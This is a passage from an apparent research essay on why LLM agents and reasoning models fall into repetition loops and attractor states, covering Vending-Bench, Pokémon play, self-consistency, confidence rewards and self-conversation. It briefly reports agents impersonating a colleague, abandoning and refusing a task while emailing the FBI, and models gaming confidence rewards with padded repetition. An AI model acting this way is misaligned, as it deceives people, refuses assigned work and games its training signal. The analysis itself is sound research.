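If the loop had lasted 1,000 steps, the share would have been 67% by token and 91% by step, but still 10% by run. The token average is the right one for estimating the cost of running the agents, and the run average is right for estimating how often an agent ends up in this condition. The step average mostly depends on when the software stopped the tenth run.

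The error margins are just as misleading. Treating the 200 steps as independent gives a 95% interval of 43% to 57%, but the effective sample size is far smaller. Counting runs instead gives one in ten, with a 95% interval of about 0.3% to 45%, which fairly reflects the researcher's uncertainty.

A single loop can fill most of a real transcript. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen et al., 2026) describes an agent that had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner for the location of some code. It renamed its chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and then spent 81 of its 98 actions reporting that it was waiting for a reply. Someone labeling each action separately might count 81 instances of patience or commitment to the goal, but all of them follow from one false belief about who had received the message.

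Loops also inflate step counts, which researchers may use to measure how much work a task requires. After DeLoop training, Qwen3-8B averaged four steps or fewer on 164 of the 300 CodeGym problems. It solved 30.1% of its runs on these problems in an average of 2.7 steps, while the untrained model solved the same share in an average of 13.0. Most of the untrained model's steps evidently did not improve its accuracy.

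Deleting the repeated steps doesn't make looping runs comparable with others. Chen and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B's looping runs averaged 6.5 looping actions but were 10.5 actions longer than its other runs. On average, then, at least four of the extra actions were not looping actions, perhaps because the problems were harder. Sampling from late in a run is also risky, because looping actions made up 4% of the first five steps and 43% of steps 15 to 19, counting from zero, in the runs that got that far.

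Long runs loop more often even without summarizing, so a study of loops that selects long runs can overstate the effect of summarizing. Gemini 3.1 Pro looped in 61.9% of the runs long enough to trigger a summary and in 21.3% of runs with its full history, a ratio of 2.9. When Chen and colleagues compared the same problems in both conditions, the full-history rate was 33.1% and the ratio fell to 1.9.

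### Stress and despair at a vending machine

Some of the best-known looping transcripts read like breakdowns. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) calls an agent's shift from coherent mistakes to loops, self-contradiction and invented tool results a "meltdown", and detects it from the entropy of tool calls in a sliding window. This kind of measure can't show why an agent broke down, and it may miss some loops. If the entropy depends only on how often each call occurs, an endless cycle through four calls has an entropy of two bits, the same as productive work that uses four calls equally.

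In *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), models ran a simulated vending machine business. The agent began with $500, paid a $2 daily fee and ordered stock by email. It could see the latest 30,000 tokens of its history and save notes elsewhere. In its shortest run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet assumed an order had arrived when it hadn't yet, couldn't stock the machine, and decided to close the business. When the daily fee continued, it wrote to the FBI to report a cybercrime. At message 391 of 1,076, it refused to continue, saying the business was dead. Nearly two-thirds of the transcript came after that refusal.

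Backlund and Petersson call this a meltdown and describe the model as "stressed", in quotation marks. They write that Gemini 1.5 Pro "falls into despair" in a similar situation. Their description captures something that "literal copying" would not, because the text kept changing. Sonnet's later messages included a mock crime database and an appeal to the laws of physics. Claude 3.5 Haiku accused a supplier of cheating it and sent daily demands whose deadlines shrank from 30 days to one second. A detector of exact repeats would miss these messages.

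The software made repetition more likely. Whenever a model replied without using a tool, the software sent it the message "Continue on your mission by using your tools." Sonnet's context therefore filled with refusals in reply to the same prompt, and continuing that pattern would produce another refusal whether or not the model was in anything like a state of stress. In its refusal at message 391, Sonnet said that any further message would get the same response.

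The worst run by OpenAI's o3-mini had the same structure without the emotional language. After a similar mistake about a delivery, the model began writing that it was advancing to the next day instead of calling the tool to do so. It kept receiving the same prompt and giving nearly the same reply for about 1,300 messages. Copying is a good explanation for this run. The emotional words in Sonnet's transcript may be evidence of what started the loop, but the loop's persistence is weak evidence of an emotion, because a model can repeat an unemotional sentence for just as long.

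The evidence is mixed on whether lost records explain these runs. Backlund and Petersson found almost no correlation (0.17) across nine models between the day the agent's memory filled up and the day its sales stopped. They conclude that growing input length can't be the whole explanation, but the correlation doesn't test the effect of lost records. Old messages start to disappear only once the memory is full, so lost records should cause trouble after that day, and sales did stop later in seven of the nine models. However, GPT-4o mini did worse with a memory of 60,000 tokens than with 30,000, even though a larger memory keeps more records. Most failures began when the agent treated an expected delivery date as proof of delivery. It had the email with the date, so this mistake wasn't caused by lost information.

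An uncorrected false belief is probably the best explanation for how these episodes began. In one run that supports this, Gemini 2.0 Flash declared at message 245 that its business had failed, and more than 700 messages later it was begging to be saved from "existential dread". Then it noticed that a delivery email had arrived after it tried to stock the machine. It restocked and made some sales. If the hundreds of despairing messages were what kept the model in despair, noticing the date of an email shouldn't have been enough to end it.

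If financial pressure caused the breakdowns, removing it should have helped. When Backlund and Petersson set the daily fee to zero for GPT-4o mini, its sales didn't increase, and it seemed to get stuck waiting for the next day. This is only slight evidence against stress as the cause, because it comes from five runs of a different model.

### Panic and fixation in Pokémon

Google's technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes similar behavior in Gemini 2.5 Pro as it played *Pokémon Blue*. The model spent many hours looking for tea to give a thirsty guard. The tea exists in later remakes of the game but not in this version. The report calls such episodes "fixations on delusions".

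Here the summaries may have done harm by preserving false statements, whereas the problem in CodeGym was lost information. The software summarized the model's actions every 100 turns, compressed the summaries again every 1,000, and kept a separate list of goals. Once a false statement appeared in several of these places, the model kept reading it back, which the report calls "context poisoning". The report also notes that with more than about 100,000 tokens of context, the agent tended to repeat past actions instead of making new plans, as a copying explanation would predict.

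For the second playthrough, the model was told to act as a newcomer and disregard what it knew about the game, and it avoided several of these mistakes. This suggests that the search for tea began with a memory of the wrong game, though comparing two runs can't establish that.

*Gemini 2.5* describes another pattern, which it calls "agent panic." When its Pokémon were low on health, the model's written thoughts repeatedly returned to the need to heal or escape, and its reasoning seemed to get worse. It sometimes stopped using its pathfinding tool altogether. The report says only that the situation causes the model to "simulate" panic. The evidence is qualitative, and low health is also a sign of a difficult moment in the game, which could produce both the repeated thoughts and the lapses without either causing the other.

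### What would tell the explanations apart?

The program around a model can cause repetition, so the program needs checking first. Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Do Not Stop*, searched the code of 6,549 agent projects and confirmed 68 places, in 47 projects, where a cycle of model or tool calls had no effective limit. In one, the program called the model again for as long as the model kept requesting web searches. Such a flaw can make a brief lapse last indefinitely, though it doesn't make every run loop. The program may also write text that looks like the agent's. Wang and colleagues found 25 failed runs in which a content filter stopped the agent and the software then printed a final answer that no agent had written.

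The remaining explanations predict different results if a researcher saves a run during a loop, edits the context and lets the agent continue:

- If copying sustains the loop, reducing the repeated messages to a single copy should weaken it, even if no facts change.
- If a lost record is responsible, restoring the earlier call and its result should stop the repeat, as it usually did in CodeGym.
- If the cause is a false belief, a plain correction, such as the true delivery time, should work even with all the repeated messages left in place.

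More than one of these could be true of the same run. A false belief might start a loop that copying then sustains, in which case a correction would work early but not late. Wang and colleagues found repeated steps in 33 of 95 failed runs, and traced them to wrong decisions in 17 cases, invented facts in seven and misread observations in six. Agents that made a new plan typically changed their next action and kept the false belief, so the loop came back in another form. (Claude annotated these runs, and no human has yet checked a sample.)

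Panic is harder to test, because a model's internal state while it plays depends on the same context as its words. To test whether alarming content matters beyond the repetition and the difficulty of the situation, a researcher could take one saved position from the Pokémon game and insert either an alarmed thought about healing or a neutral one about checking the map, once or 20 times. If 20 neutral thoughts made the model neglect its pathfinding tool as often as 20 alarmed ones, repetition would explain the lapse without any reference to "panic". If a single alarmed thought were enough and the neutral ones had no effect, the result would support the psychological description, because copying wouldn't predict it.

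## Is repeated output evidence of stable reasoning or self-consistency?

A model's repeated answers approach independent evidence of a stable conclusion only when they come from separate runs that start from the same question, because those runs have no access to one another's output. In a conversation or within a single chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes before its final answer), the model produces each new answer with the earlier ones in its context, so it may simply have copied them.

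### Votes from separate runs

Self-consistency, a method that Xuezhi Wang and colleagues introduced in 2022, relies on separate runs. The model answers the same question several times from scratch, with some randomness in its choice of tokens, and the method selects the most common final answer. *The Cost of Reasoning* (Welch, Konuk and Smith, 2026) also uses the share of runs that gave that answer as a measure of confidence.

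Suppose a question has two possible answers and each run is right with probability 0.6, independently of the others. The majority of five runs is right when at least three of them are, which has probability

$$10(0.6)^3(0.4)^2 + 5(0.6)^4(0.4) + (0.6)^5 \approx 0.68.$$

If one answer has a 0.6 probability of being right, five copies of it have the same probability, so their agreement adds no evidence that the answer is correct. Five runs with greedy decoding usually produce such copies.

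Even when sampling is quite random, the runs come from the same model and share its mistakes. Suppose the model is right 90% of the time on six questions out of ten and 15% of the time on the other four, for an average accuracy of 60%. A majority vote of five runs is right 99% of the time on the easier questions and under 3% of the time on the harder ones, which raises overall accuracy only to 61%. Adding votes wouldn't help, because accuracy approaches 60%, the share of questions that the model usually gets right. Across questions, the correlation between runs is 0.56, so five runs are worth about 1.5 independent answers. High agreement doesn't guarantee a correct answer either, since on the harder questions an average of 85% of the runs agree on the wrong one.

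Agreement among a model's answers can rise while accuracy falls. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, trained a small Qwen3 model on math problems and rewarded each response that matched the model's own majority answer. At first it did as well as or better than a model trained on the true answers. Later, accuracy on three competition benchmarks fell while the reward kept rising.

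Their mathematics explains why. Let $p$ be the probability of the majority answer and $\beta$ the strength of a penalty for moving away from the current model. If training went all the way to the optimum in each round, the new probability would be

$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + 1 - p}.$$

With $\beta = 1$, an answer that starts at 60% rises to 80% after one round, 92% after two and 97% after three. The formula doesn't depend on whether the answer is correct, so a wrong majority answer grows as fast as a right one. Real training takes smaller steps in the same direction.

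### Answers the model can already see

Welch and colleagues tested how keeping earlier answers in view affects a model's later ones. They gave Qwen3-VL-8B, which reads images and text, 200 visual math problems and repeatedly asked it to reason further and answer again in the same conversation. After one round, the probability of the answer jumped to nearly 1 and stayed there. They comment that the model was becoming more likely to repeat itself without becoming more accurate.

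The same thing happens on a smaller scale within one chain of thought. The more often the eventual answer appeared in the reasoning, the higher the probability the model gave it at the end, even when it was wrong. The number of mentions had almost no correlation with agreement among separate runs.

The table shows how well two measures of confidence separated right answers from wrong ones, with and without written reasoning. A score of 1 means every right answer ranked above every wrong one, and a random ranking scores about 0.

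| Task | Answer probability, no reasoning → reasoning | Agreement among 10 runs, no reasoning → reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Pet breeds | 0.71 → 0.23 | 0.53 → 0.26 |
| General knowledge about images | 0.53 → 0.24 | 0.44 → 0.48 |
| Expert-level questions | 0.45 → 0.12 | 0.11 → 0.43 |
| Visual math | 0.43 → 0.22 | 0.35 → 0.68 |

With reasoning, answer probability became a worse guide on all four tasks, even those where the model became more accurate. Agreement became a better guide on three tasks but a worse one on pet breeds, so it isn't reliable on every task.

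Welch and colleagues tested whether the mentions were responsible by masking every exact mention of the final answer in 3,900 chains of thought about general knowledge and recomputing that answer's probability. The ranking score rose from 0.14 to 0.48, close to the score of 0.50 without reasoning. Masking the same number of random tokens raised it only to 0.21. On visual math, masking the answer raised the score from 0.12 to 0.20, compared with 0.52 without reasoning. A calculation can make its result obvious without stating it, so masking the stated answer may leave most of the effect in place.

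These chains of thought averaged only about 50 tokens on the general-knowledge questions, so even a short chain of thought with nothing like a loop can inflate a model's confidence in its answer. A chain of thought that states its conclusion 86 times is an extreme case of this ordinary effect.

### Does ranking by confidence favor loops?

Entropy falls during a loop, so a method that selects confident text may select loops. Even in ordinary output, a fair amount of confident text is copied. In *Low-Perplexity LLM-Generated Sequences and Where To Find Them*, Wuhrmann, Kucherenko and Kucharavy (2025) collected six-token stretches of Pythia's output in which every token had a probability of at least 0.9. Of these, 21% repeated part of the prompt.

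*Deep Think with Confidence* (2025) describes DeepConf, a method that scores each chain of thought by the model's confidence and takes a vote among only the highest-scoring ones. Its simplest score is an average over all tokens. Suppose a response contains 2,000 ordinary tokens with an average probability of 0.7, followed by 6,000 tokens of a loop at 0.99. The overall average is 0.92, although the reasoning is no better than in a response that stopped after 2,000 tokens. DeepConf uses a different formula, but its score also rises when probability is concentrated on a few tokens. In DeepConf's larger tests, about 51 of 512 responses passed the filter. If 26 of the 512 got stuck on the same wrong answer and received the highest scores, that answer would win the vote.

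Scoring only part of the response doesn't necessarily help:

- *Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) tests a version of DeepConf that uses only the last 2,048 tokens. A loop at the end of a response could fill all of them.
- *Inference Time Optimization with Confidence Dynamics* (2026) reports that confidence rises more toward the end of correct responses than of wrong ones. It also rises when a response ends in a loop, so a stuck response could pass for a correct one.
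- *Filtered Reasoning Score* (2026) averages only the least probable 10% of tokens. This sounds safer, but in the example above, 10% of the looping response is 800 tokens, or the least probable 40% of its ordinary text. A response without the loop would be judged on its worst 200 tokens and get a lower score.

A loop that runs until the token limit usually has no final answer, so it isn't counted in the vote. Loops can still affect the vote when a response repeats a conclusion and then finishes, or states an answer before getting stuck. DeepConf's average confidence separated right from wrong responses on 30 competition problems, so loops can't have dominated the ranking there. It seems that no one has tested whether confidence filters select loops more often than chance, but this would be easy to check by comparing loop rates before and after filtering.

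### Training a model on its own confidence

There is direct evidence that rewarding a model for confidence can do harm. Many methods that reward confidence score a response by the average log-probability of its tokens, which favors low perplexity, or by low average entropy, which has a similar effect. Suppose 1,000 tokens of reasoning have an average log-probability of −0.5. If the model adds 1,000 repeated tokens at −0.01 each, the reward rises to about −0.26 without any further reasoning.

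He et al. compared five training rewards that can be computed without knowing the correct answers. Two of them were based on per-token averages, and under these the model learned to pad its responses with repetition. When the reward was the product of all the token probabilities, responses became too short, because every extra token lowers the product. Majority voting and "self-certainty", which measures how far the next-token probabilities are from uniform, degraded more slowly. The researchers also varied four training settings, and nearly every combination eventually failed.

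Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?*, found a different balance between the two failures. They trained R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on 6,753 programming problems with four confidence rewards, and compared it with a version rewarded for passing real tests. After 100 steps, average response length had fallen from about 7,300 tokens to roughly 1,000 or less with the confidence rewards, but only to 5,300 with real tests. The repetition ratio rose from 0.001 to between 0.017 and 0.030 with the confidence rewards, and to 0.002 with real tests. Repetition stayed low despite the large relative increase, so the models trained on confidence rewards mostly gained confidence by writing less. But in another experiment, on 279 problems, one of the rewards raised the ratio to 0.18.

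Confidence rose for both right and wrong programs, which made it less useful for telling them apart. Accuracy improved early with some of the rewards and then declined. With self-certainty as the reward, accuracy had fallen to 9.3% by step 200, while the model trained on real tests had reached 15.4% by step 100.

He and colleagues also trained a model on 25 math problems one at a time, using a confidence reward. In 22 cases, training only strengthened the model's initial preference, right or wrong. Two answers changed from wrong to right and one from right to wrong. When a model answers more consistently after such training, it has usually just become more likely to repeat the answer it already preferred. Training on problems that the model mostly got wrong still corrected its answers to two other problems, so strengthening its preferences can help where they already favor the correct answer.

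Training a model on its own text doesn't by itself make it overconfident. *Temperature, Not Knowledge* (2026) argues that the expected change is zero if the model trains on exact samples of its own output. It reports that entropy stayed flat over five rounds of such training. Choosing the samples by confidence made overconfidence worse, but that experiment was run only once. Repetition can also come to dominate a model's output under other rewards. In *Stop Summation* (2025), a second model graded each step of the reasoning and a checker verified the final answer. Training collapsed within five updates once long, repetitive responses began to pass as correct.

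Training a model to imitate a few loops seems much less dangerous than rewarding loops, probably because a reward can favor them again in every round. When Pipis and colleagues deliberately added loops to 1% of the training walks in one of their graph tasks, the model looped slightly more and was slightly less accurate at a temperature of 0.2.

### Cycles in reasoning graphs

Some researchers regard returning to an earlier state as a sign of good reasoning. In *Topology of Reasoning*, Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025) mapped each response as a path through 200 clusters of hidden states and counted a cycle whenever the path returned to a cluster it had left. Duan and colleagues later used this path mapping to study loops.

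R1-Distill-Qwen-32B averaged about five cycles per response on grade-school math problems, far more than its base model. Cycles were more common on harder problems, and larger models in the family tended to have more cycles and higher accuracy. Minegishi and colleagues suggest that going back to earlier steps lets a model refine and correct its work.

Repetition loops also produce cycles. Minegishi and colleagues anticipated this and excluded cases where a path stays in the same cluster, which removes a loop of one repeated line (A, A, A, A) but not one that alternates between two (A, B, A, B). Their cycle count is the largest number of visits to any one cluster, so a model that alternated between the same two lines 40 times would score about 40, far more than a model that went back once, found its mistake and solved the problem.

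Longer responses would also contain more cycles by chance. A path that moved at random among 200 clusters, never staying put, would return to an earlier one in about 17% of 10-line responses and nearly all 50-line responses. Reasoning models write longer responses than base models, and both write more on harder problems, so we would expect more cycles in both cases even if returning to an earlier cluster had no benefit. The link between cycles and accuracy across model sizes is also weak evidence, because it rests on four models that differ in many other ways.

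Loops probably explain little of the result on grade-school problems, where they should be rare. They could matter more on competition problems, where R1-Distill-Qwen-32B often loops at temperature 0. Duan and colleagues found loops in about 7% of its responses even at temperature 0.6. Minegishi and colleagues found a cycle in every response from the 14-billion-parameter model, yet it was less accurate than the 32-billion one. They attribute the smaller model's extra cycles to repeated switching between languages.

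In a useful recheck, the model's path returns to an earlier cluster and then goes somewhere new, or at least could have, whereas in a loop it follows the same route after each return. Counting new transitions after each return, in responses of equal length, would therefore distinguish the two better than counting returns.

### Does a recheck compute anything?

A recheck is only useful if it could have failed. Suppose a model's first answer is right with probability 0.6, a recheck always confirms a right answer, and it confirms a wrong one with probability $c$. After a confirmation, the probability that the answer is right is

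$$\frac{0.6}{0.6 + 0.4c}.$$

The probability that the answer is correct rises to 0.88 if the recheck lets through a fifth of wrong answers, but only to 0.61 if it lets through 95% of them. Copying lets every wrong answer through, so the probability stays at 0.6, as with the five copied votes.

When models actually recheck an answer, they seem to accept it too easily. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) examined 3,427 responses from each of eight reasoning models on math problems, and used another model to find every point at which a response reached a possible answer. Over 90% of the later passages repeated the previous answer, whether it was right or wrong, and usually under 2% corrected a wrong answer. The reasoning after the first answer took up 17% to 48% of the tokens but raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

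Even a perfect checker confirms answers that are already right, so the 90% figure alone doesn't show that the checks were ineffective. The small gains are stronger evidence. If first answers were right 70% of the time, a gain of 3.5 points would mean a net correction of only 12% of the wrong ones. On an open-ended task in *Illusions of reflection* (2025), models that reflected on a failure repeated the same type of failure in 85% of 567 attempts, although reflecting raised their overall pass rates.

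A model that repeats an answer may have recomputed it each time. *The Readout Shortcut* (Liu, 2026) tests whether models copy an answer or work it out. Liu took grade-school math problems that three small models had solved, edited the models' reasoning, and had them complete the final answer. The table shows how often each model still got it right.

| Reasoning the model could see | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-2-2B |
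|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11% | 2% | 1% |
| Correct steps, wrong final number | 8% | 8% | 1% |
| Correct steps, cut off before the final number | 40% | 18% | 6% |
| Same, plus a closing sentence without a number | 46% | 20% | 21% |

When the wrong number was present, Qwen and Llama copied it more than 90% of the time and Gemma 57% of the time. Removing it raised accuracy by 5 to 32 points, so the models could sometimes finish the calculation but didn't when they had a number to copy. In most of the cases that removal corrected, only one arithmetic operation was missing.

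Wording also mattered. Qwen copied a wrong number 77% of the time when the text presented it as a correction to the answer, but only 21% of the time when the same number followed "Note:". Copying therefore depended on whether a number resembled an answer, not just on how recent it was, and a loop that keeps restating a conclusion keeps supplying text that resembles an answer.

Liu also notes that when the models wrote freely, their final answers matched the last number in their reasoning about 97% of the time, and over 90% of the time when those answers were wrong. This adds little, because a model that calculated a wrong answer would also write it last. The edited reasoning is much better evidence, but it covers only the final step, and models with 7 to 8 billion parameters were more selective, rejecting an inserted wrong number at least 70% of the time.

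Farahani, Penzkofer and Johansson (2026), in *To Copy or Not to Copy*, steered models between copying from the context and recalling facts from training, and found it easier to induce copying than to restore recall. Identifying a computed value inside a model is harder. *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (2026) re-examined hidden states that seemed to contain an intermediate result in arithmetic. These states held more than separate copies of the two inputs, but a stricter test couldn't establish whether the model had carried out the required operation.

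*Cognitive Decision Routing in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a test that could also be used on loops. After the model works through a problem, researchers change one digit of its proposed answer, keep or delete the earlier calculation, and ask for a new answer. The model is copying if it repeats the altered digit, but if it restores the original digit, it may have either recalculated the answer or copied it from the earlier calculation, where it can also appear. In a loop, every earlier pass contains another copy of the original answer, so researchers would have to change all of them.

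## When a model is fed its own output, what is being measured?

Some experiments feed a model's output back to it on purpose. The model paraphrases its own paraphrase, revises its own draft, or talks to a copy of itself for dozens of turns. Researchers then look at where the process settles. A stable end state may come from the model or from the procedure, though researchers often treat it as a fact about the model.

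A calculator illustrates the problem. If you set it to radians, enter any number and keep pressing the cosine key, the display settles at about 0.739. Every working calculator does this, so the result doesn't distinguish one calculator from another. If you keep pressing the square-root key instead, any positive number goes to 1.

### Paraphrases that alternate

In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) had eight models paraphrase 1,000 English sentences for 15 rounds. In each round, the model was given only the latest version and wrote ten candidates, and the most probable one went on to the next round. The versions began to alternate, even though there are many ways to reword a sentence. In one example, GPT-4o-mini called the filibuster a "safeguard" in its seventh and ninth versions, which differed by one word, and a "protection" in the eighth.

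To measure the alternation, the researchers averaged how similar each version $T_k$ was to the one two rounds later:

$$\tau = \frac{1}{M-2}\sum_{k=1}^{M-2}\bigl[1 - d(T_k, T_{k+2})\bigr].$$

Here $M$ is the number of rounds and $d$ is an edit distance, scaled to run from 0 for identical texts to 1. $\tau$ was 0.60 for Llama 3 70B, 0.81 for GPT-4o and 0.86 for Qwen2.5-7B. A text that had stopped changing would also score 1, so $\tau$ alone doesn't establish a cycle. Comparing every pair of rounds does establish one, because the odd-numbered versions resembled one another, as did the even-numbered ones, and the two groups differed.

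Wang and colleagues attribute the cycles to self-reinforcement combined with a reversible task, since if B is a good paraphrase of A, then A is a good paraphrase of B. Over the rounds, each version became more predictable from the one before, and the earlier version became almost as predictable from the later one. The model probably tends to produce the same few wordings for a given meaning, so an instruction to reword one of them leads to another. It can't be literally copying, as in a repetition loop, because the version from two rounds back is no longer in the context.

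The best evidence about the period is that the cycle grew to three steps when the model also saw the previous version and had to differ from both that and the current one. Polishing a text, clarifying it, making it formal and translating it back and forth all produced two-step cycles, with scores from 0.65 to 0.87. The cycle also persisted at higher temperatures, with random switching among four prompts, and even when alternating among four models, which suggests that the models tend toward many of the same wordings.

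The task therefore seems to determine the period, though models differ in how closely they follow it. A prompt that demanded more varied grammar weakened the cycle, lowering GPT-4o-mini's score from 0.80 to 0.67, and so did passing on less probable candidates. The instruction to keep rewording would be enough to explain why a model alternates between two versions of an answer, though an observer might take this for indecision.

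### Conversations that can't end

A 2026 Alignment Forum post, *models have some pretty funny attractor states*, describes 30-turn conversations between two copies of a model. Each conversation started from one of five open-ended prompts, such as "Feel free to pursue whatever you want." Some ended in farewells that took up 30 to 50% of the turns. In others, the copies turned a big question into a governance framework and then refined its procedures until the turns ran out. GPT-5.2 tended to design systems. When the prompt asked for a conversation about climbing, its copies discussed how gyms grade routes and ended up repeatedly sending each other "Grades are local" and "Different gym, different scale."

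One reading is that the end state reveals a disposition of the model. The end states were roughly consistent across the five prompts and differed between models. When a system prompt forbade GPT-5.2 from designing frameworks or decision trees, the conversation began normally, but by turn 22 the model had produced a branching decision system.

*Open-Ended Self-Interactions* summarizes larger samples from Anthropic's own tests, with 200 conversations for each of seven Claude models. With Opus 4.1, 32% of conversations ended in capitalized affirmations and infinity symbols. With Sonnet 4.6, 66% dwindled to single emojis, and with Claude Mythos Preview, 55% ended in a coherent but circular discussion of being unable to stop. Since every conversation followed the same 30-turn procedure, these differences must come from the models.

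Models can behave differently without having different preferences. Anthropic found in 2025 that copies of Claude Opus 4 talking to each other nearly always turned to subjects such as consciousness, and according to Nautilus it described such patterns as "preferences that may exist independent from interactions with human users." Astral Codex Ten's *The Claude Bliss Attractor* offers a more modest explanation, that feeding output back makes tiny biases accumulate. If each turn had a 5% chance of moving the conversation to consciousness, and the conversation never left the subject afterward, the chance of having arrived there would be 14% after three turns and 79% after 30. The bias is real, but the procedure makes it look far stronger than it would in a short chat with a user.

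Another reading is that a long conversation of this kind pushes the model so far from its training as an assistant that it returns to patterns from pretraining, the earlier training on huge collections of text. The post tested this with intermediate versions of OLMo, an open model. With the version trained for 6,000 steps on example conversations, all five conversations ended up repeating two turns word for word, often empty courtesies. Training on preferences between responses made the conversations more varied. Reinforcement learning first produced discussions of physics and gene editing, but by step 2,300 four of the five conversations consisted of serene fragments and plant emojis.

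A simple return to pretraining would not easily explain the courtesies, which a model learns when it is trained as an assistant, or the serene style, which appeared late in training. Perhaps the model gets its tendency to copy from pretraining and the phrases from later training. With five conversations per version, the differences between neighboring versions could also be due to chance.

The conversation format could explain the farewells without either of these. The software passes on every message and requires a reply, so neither copy can end the conversation. In one conversation, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 said goodbye, exchanged empty messages for a while, and then remarked on the silence. When Mythos Preview complains that it can't end the conversation, the complaint is true, and a model could produce it by reading the transcript, as with self-reports under steering. The format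 also pairs two assistants, neither of which has a problem for the other to solve.

Changing the format had mixed effects. When one copy of Grok played a user, the two copies talked about spreadsheets, video games and fantasy football instead of drifting into abstractions, though in an increasingly manic style. When one copy of Claude played a user, the conversation still ended in a long goodbye, this time with the user closing a laptop. *Convergence of Outputs When Two Large Language Models Interact* (2025) reports that conversations between two different models also fell into repetition, within 25 turns for 35 of 50 starting sentences.

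### Changing the partner

Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, varied the model and its partner more systematically. Models debated 20 controversial topics for 20 turns with either a copy of themselves or a different model. The researchers converted each response to a vector and examined where the final vectors, or endpoints, lay. For each model $A$, they computed a separation score, the average squared distance from its endpoints to those of the nearest other model $B$, divided by the spread $W_A$ of its own endpoints. All eight models scored above 1, which the researchers take as a sign that each model has its own end region.

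The score can't fail this test. If $D$ is the distance between the centers of the two sets of endpoints, the formula reduces to

$$S = 1 + \frac{W_B + D^2}{W_A},$$

which always exceeds 1. Two models with identical endpoints would score 2, and four of the eight scored less than that. (Unequal spreads can push the score below 2 even when the centers differ, so low scores don't show that the regions overlap.) The repeated runs are better evidence. In selected settings, three runs of the same model ended in similar places, and the models still separated when Ko and Geiping replaced the assigned sides with a neutral role.

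Where a conversation ended also depended on the partner. Two different models ended 24% closer together on average when they debated each other than when each debated a copy of itself. The figure was 68% for GPT-4o mini with GPT-4.1 nano and about zero for Grok 4.1 with Gemini Flash. GPT-4.1 nano moved 67% of the way toward its partner's usual endpoint on average, compared with 27% for Claude Haiku. Haiku's partners also began to comment more on the conversation itself, as Haiku does. If GPT-4.1 nano reflects on the limits of the conversation in a transcript, this might therefore be more a result of its partner's tendencies than its own.

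### A phase transition made of newlines

The main example in *What Iterated Self-Feeding Probes of Language Models Measure* (Vera Zúñiga, 2026) is a precise physical measurement. This example is useful because such a measurement doesn't look like something a procedure could influence, whereas the end state of a conversation does.

1. Tokens fill a ring of 96 positions.
2. The software visits every position once in random order. It discards the token there and draws a new one from the model's predictions, given only the tokens within a small window.
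3. It repeats these sweeps many times without adding any outside text.
4. To measure stability, it runs a second ring that differs in one token and uses the same random numbers for both. Two identical rings would stay identical forever, so every later difference must descend from that one token.

The difference died out at low temperatures and survived above a critical temperature, which Vera Zúñiga located between 0.4343 and 0.4391. Near that temperature, differences died out according to the same laws as in directed percolation, a standard physics model of things that spread or disappear. By the usual criteria this was a phase transition, but it was an effect of the procedure, and for four months Zúñiga mistook such effects for properties of language models.

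The cause was a single token, the newline. At a temperature of 0.02, newlines filled 81 of the 96 positions. When the input to the model, Pythia-410M, contains only newlines, its most probable next token is another newline, so a patch of newlines sustains itself. Always choosing the most probable token led to this state from 18 of 24 random starts. Once newlines have taken over both rings, the rings are nearly identical and the original difference between them is lost. At the critical temperature, newlines filled about half the ring.

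Several controls removed the effect:

- Adding one token that marks the beginning of a text cut the most common token's share of the ring at temperature 0.02 from 74% to 24%.
- Masked language models, which learn to fill in a hidden word from the words on both sides, showed no transition. Their most common token never filled more than about 11% of the ring, and the difference between rings never died out.
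- With a window radius of four instead of two, Pythia looked much like the controls.

Ordinary generation doesn't have the transition either. When Vera Zúñiga changed a token in the middle of normal output from three Pythia models, the change persisted in all 96 trials because a model never rewrites earlier tokens.

Vera Zúñiga concludes that the transition is a property of the probe. I would put this less strongly if the evidence from GPT-2 medium counts, since that model went through the same procedure and never froze. Its top share was only 15%.

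The transition seems to need both a procedure that hides nearly all the context and a model that follows newlines with more newlines. In the comparison of 17 models, Vera Zúñiga found that some families keep producing newlines once they start and others don't, which is consistent with this.

### Varying the procedure, then the model

To test whether a measurement reflects the procedure or the model, a researcher can change each in turn while keeping the other fixed. If only one of these changes affects the measurement, the measurement reflects whichever was changed. The table shows how Vera Zúñiga applied this test to the ring. The growth rate is how fast the difference between two rings spreads.

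| Changed | Kept the same | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Procedure | Model | The phase transition disappeared |
| Model family and size (19 models) | Procedure | The growth rate depended on window size in the same way |
| Stage of training | Procedure | The growth rate went from negative to positive |
| Parts of the model switched off | Procedure | The chance that a difference spread at all changed, in one case from 98% to 18% |
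| Model family and procedure | – | Rankings by the top token's share held up, but rankings by growth rate didn't |

The clearest result about a model comes from tracking Pythia-410M during training. After 256 training steps, differences shrank by about 2% per sweep. After 1,000 steps, they grew by about 21% per sweep, and all 48 runs after the change from shrinking to growing had positive growth rates. But the same measure was nearly useless for comparing finished models, because it varied by only 0.05 across ten of them and ranged from 0.12 to 0.80 when the window and temperature were changed.

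Even the training result may largely reflect repetition. The growth rate had a rank correlation of 0.77 with the number of different tokens in the settled ring. When Vera Zúñiga adjusted the temperature so that an early and a late version of the model had similarly varied rings, their growth rates almost matched. A difference has less room to spread in a repetitive ring, whatever else has changed inside the model.

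The same test applies to the earlier findings. The period of the paraphrase cycles stayed at two across models but changed to three when the task changed, so it is a property of the procedure. The end states of conversations differed among Claude models under one procedure, but they also shifted when Ko and Geiping changed a model's partner, so they can't be attributed to the model or the procedure alone.

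### Nine tokens of prompt

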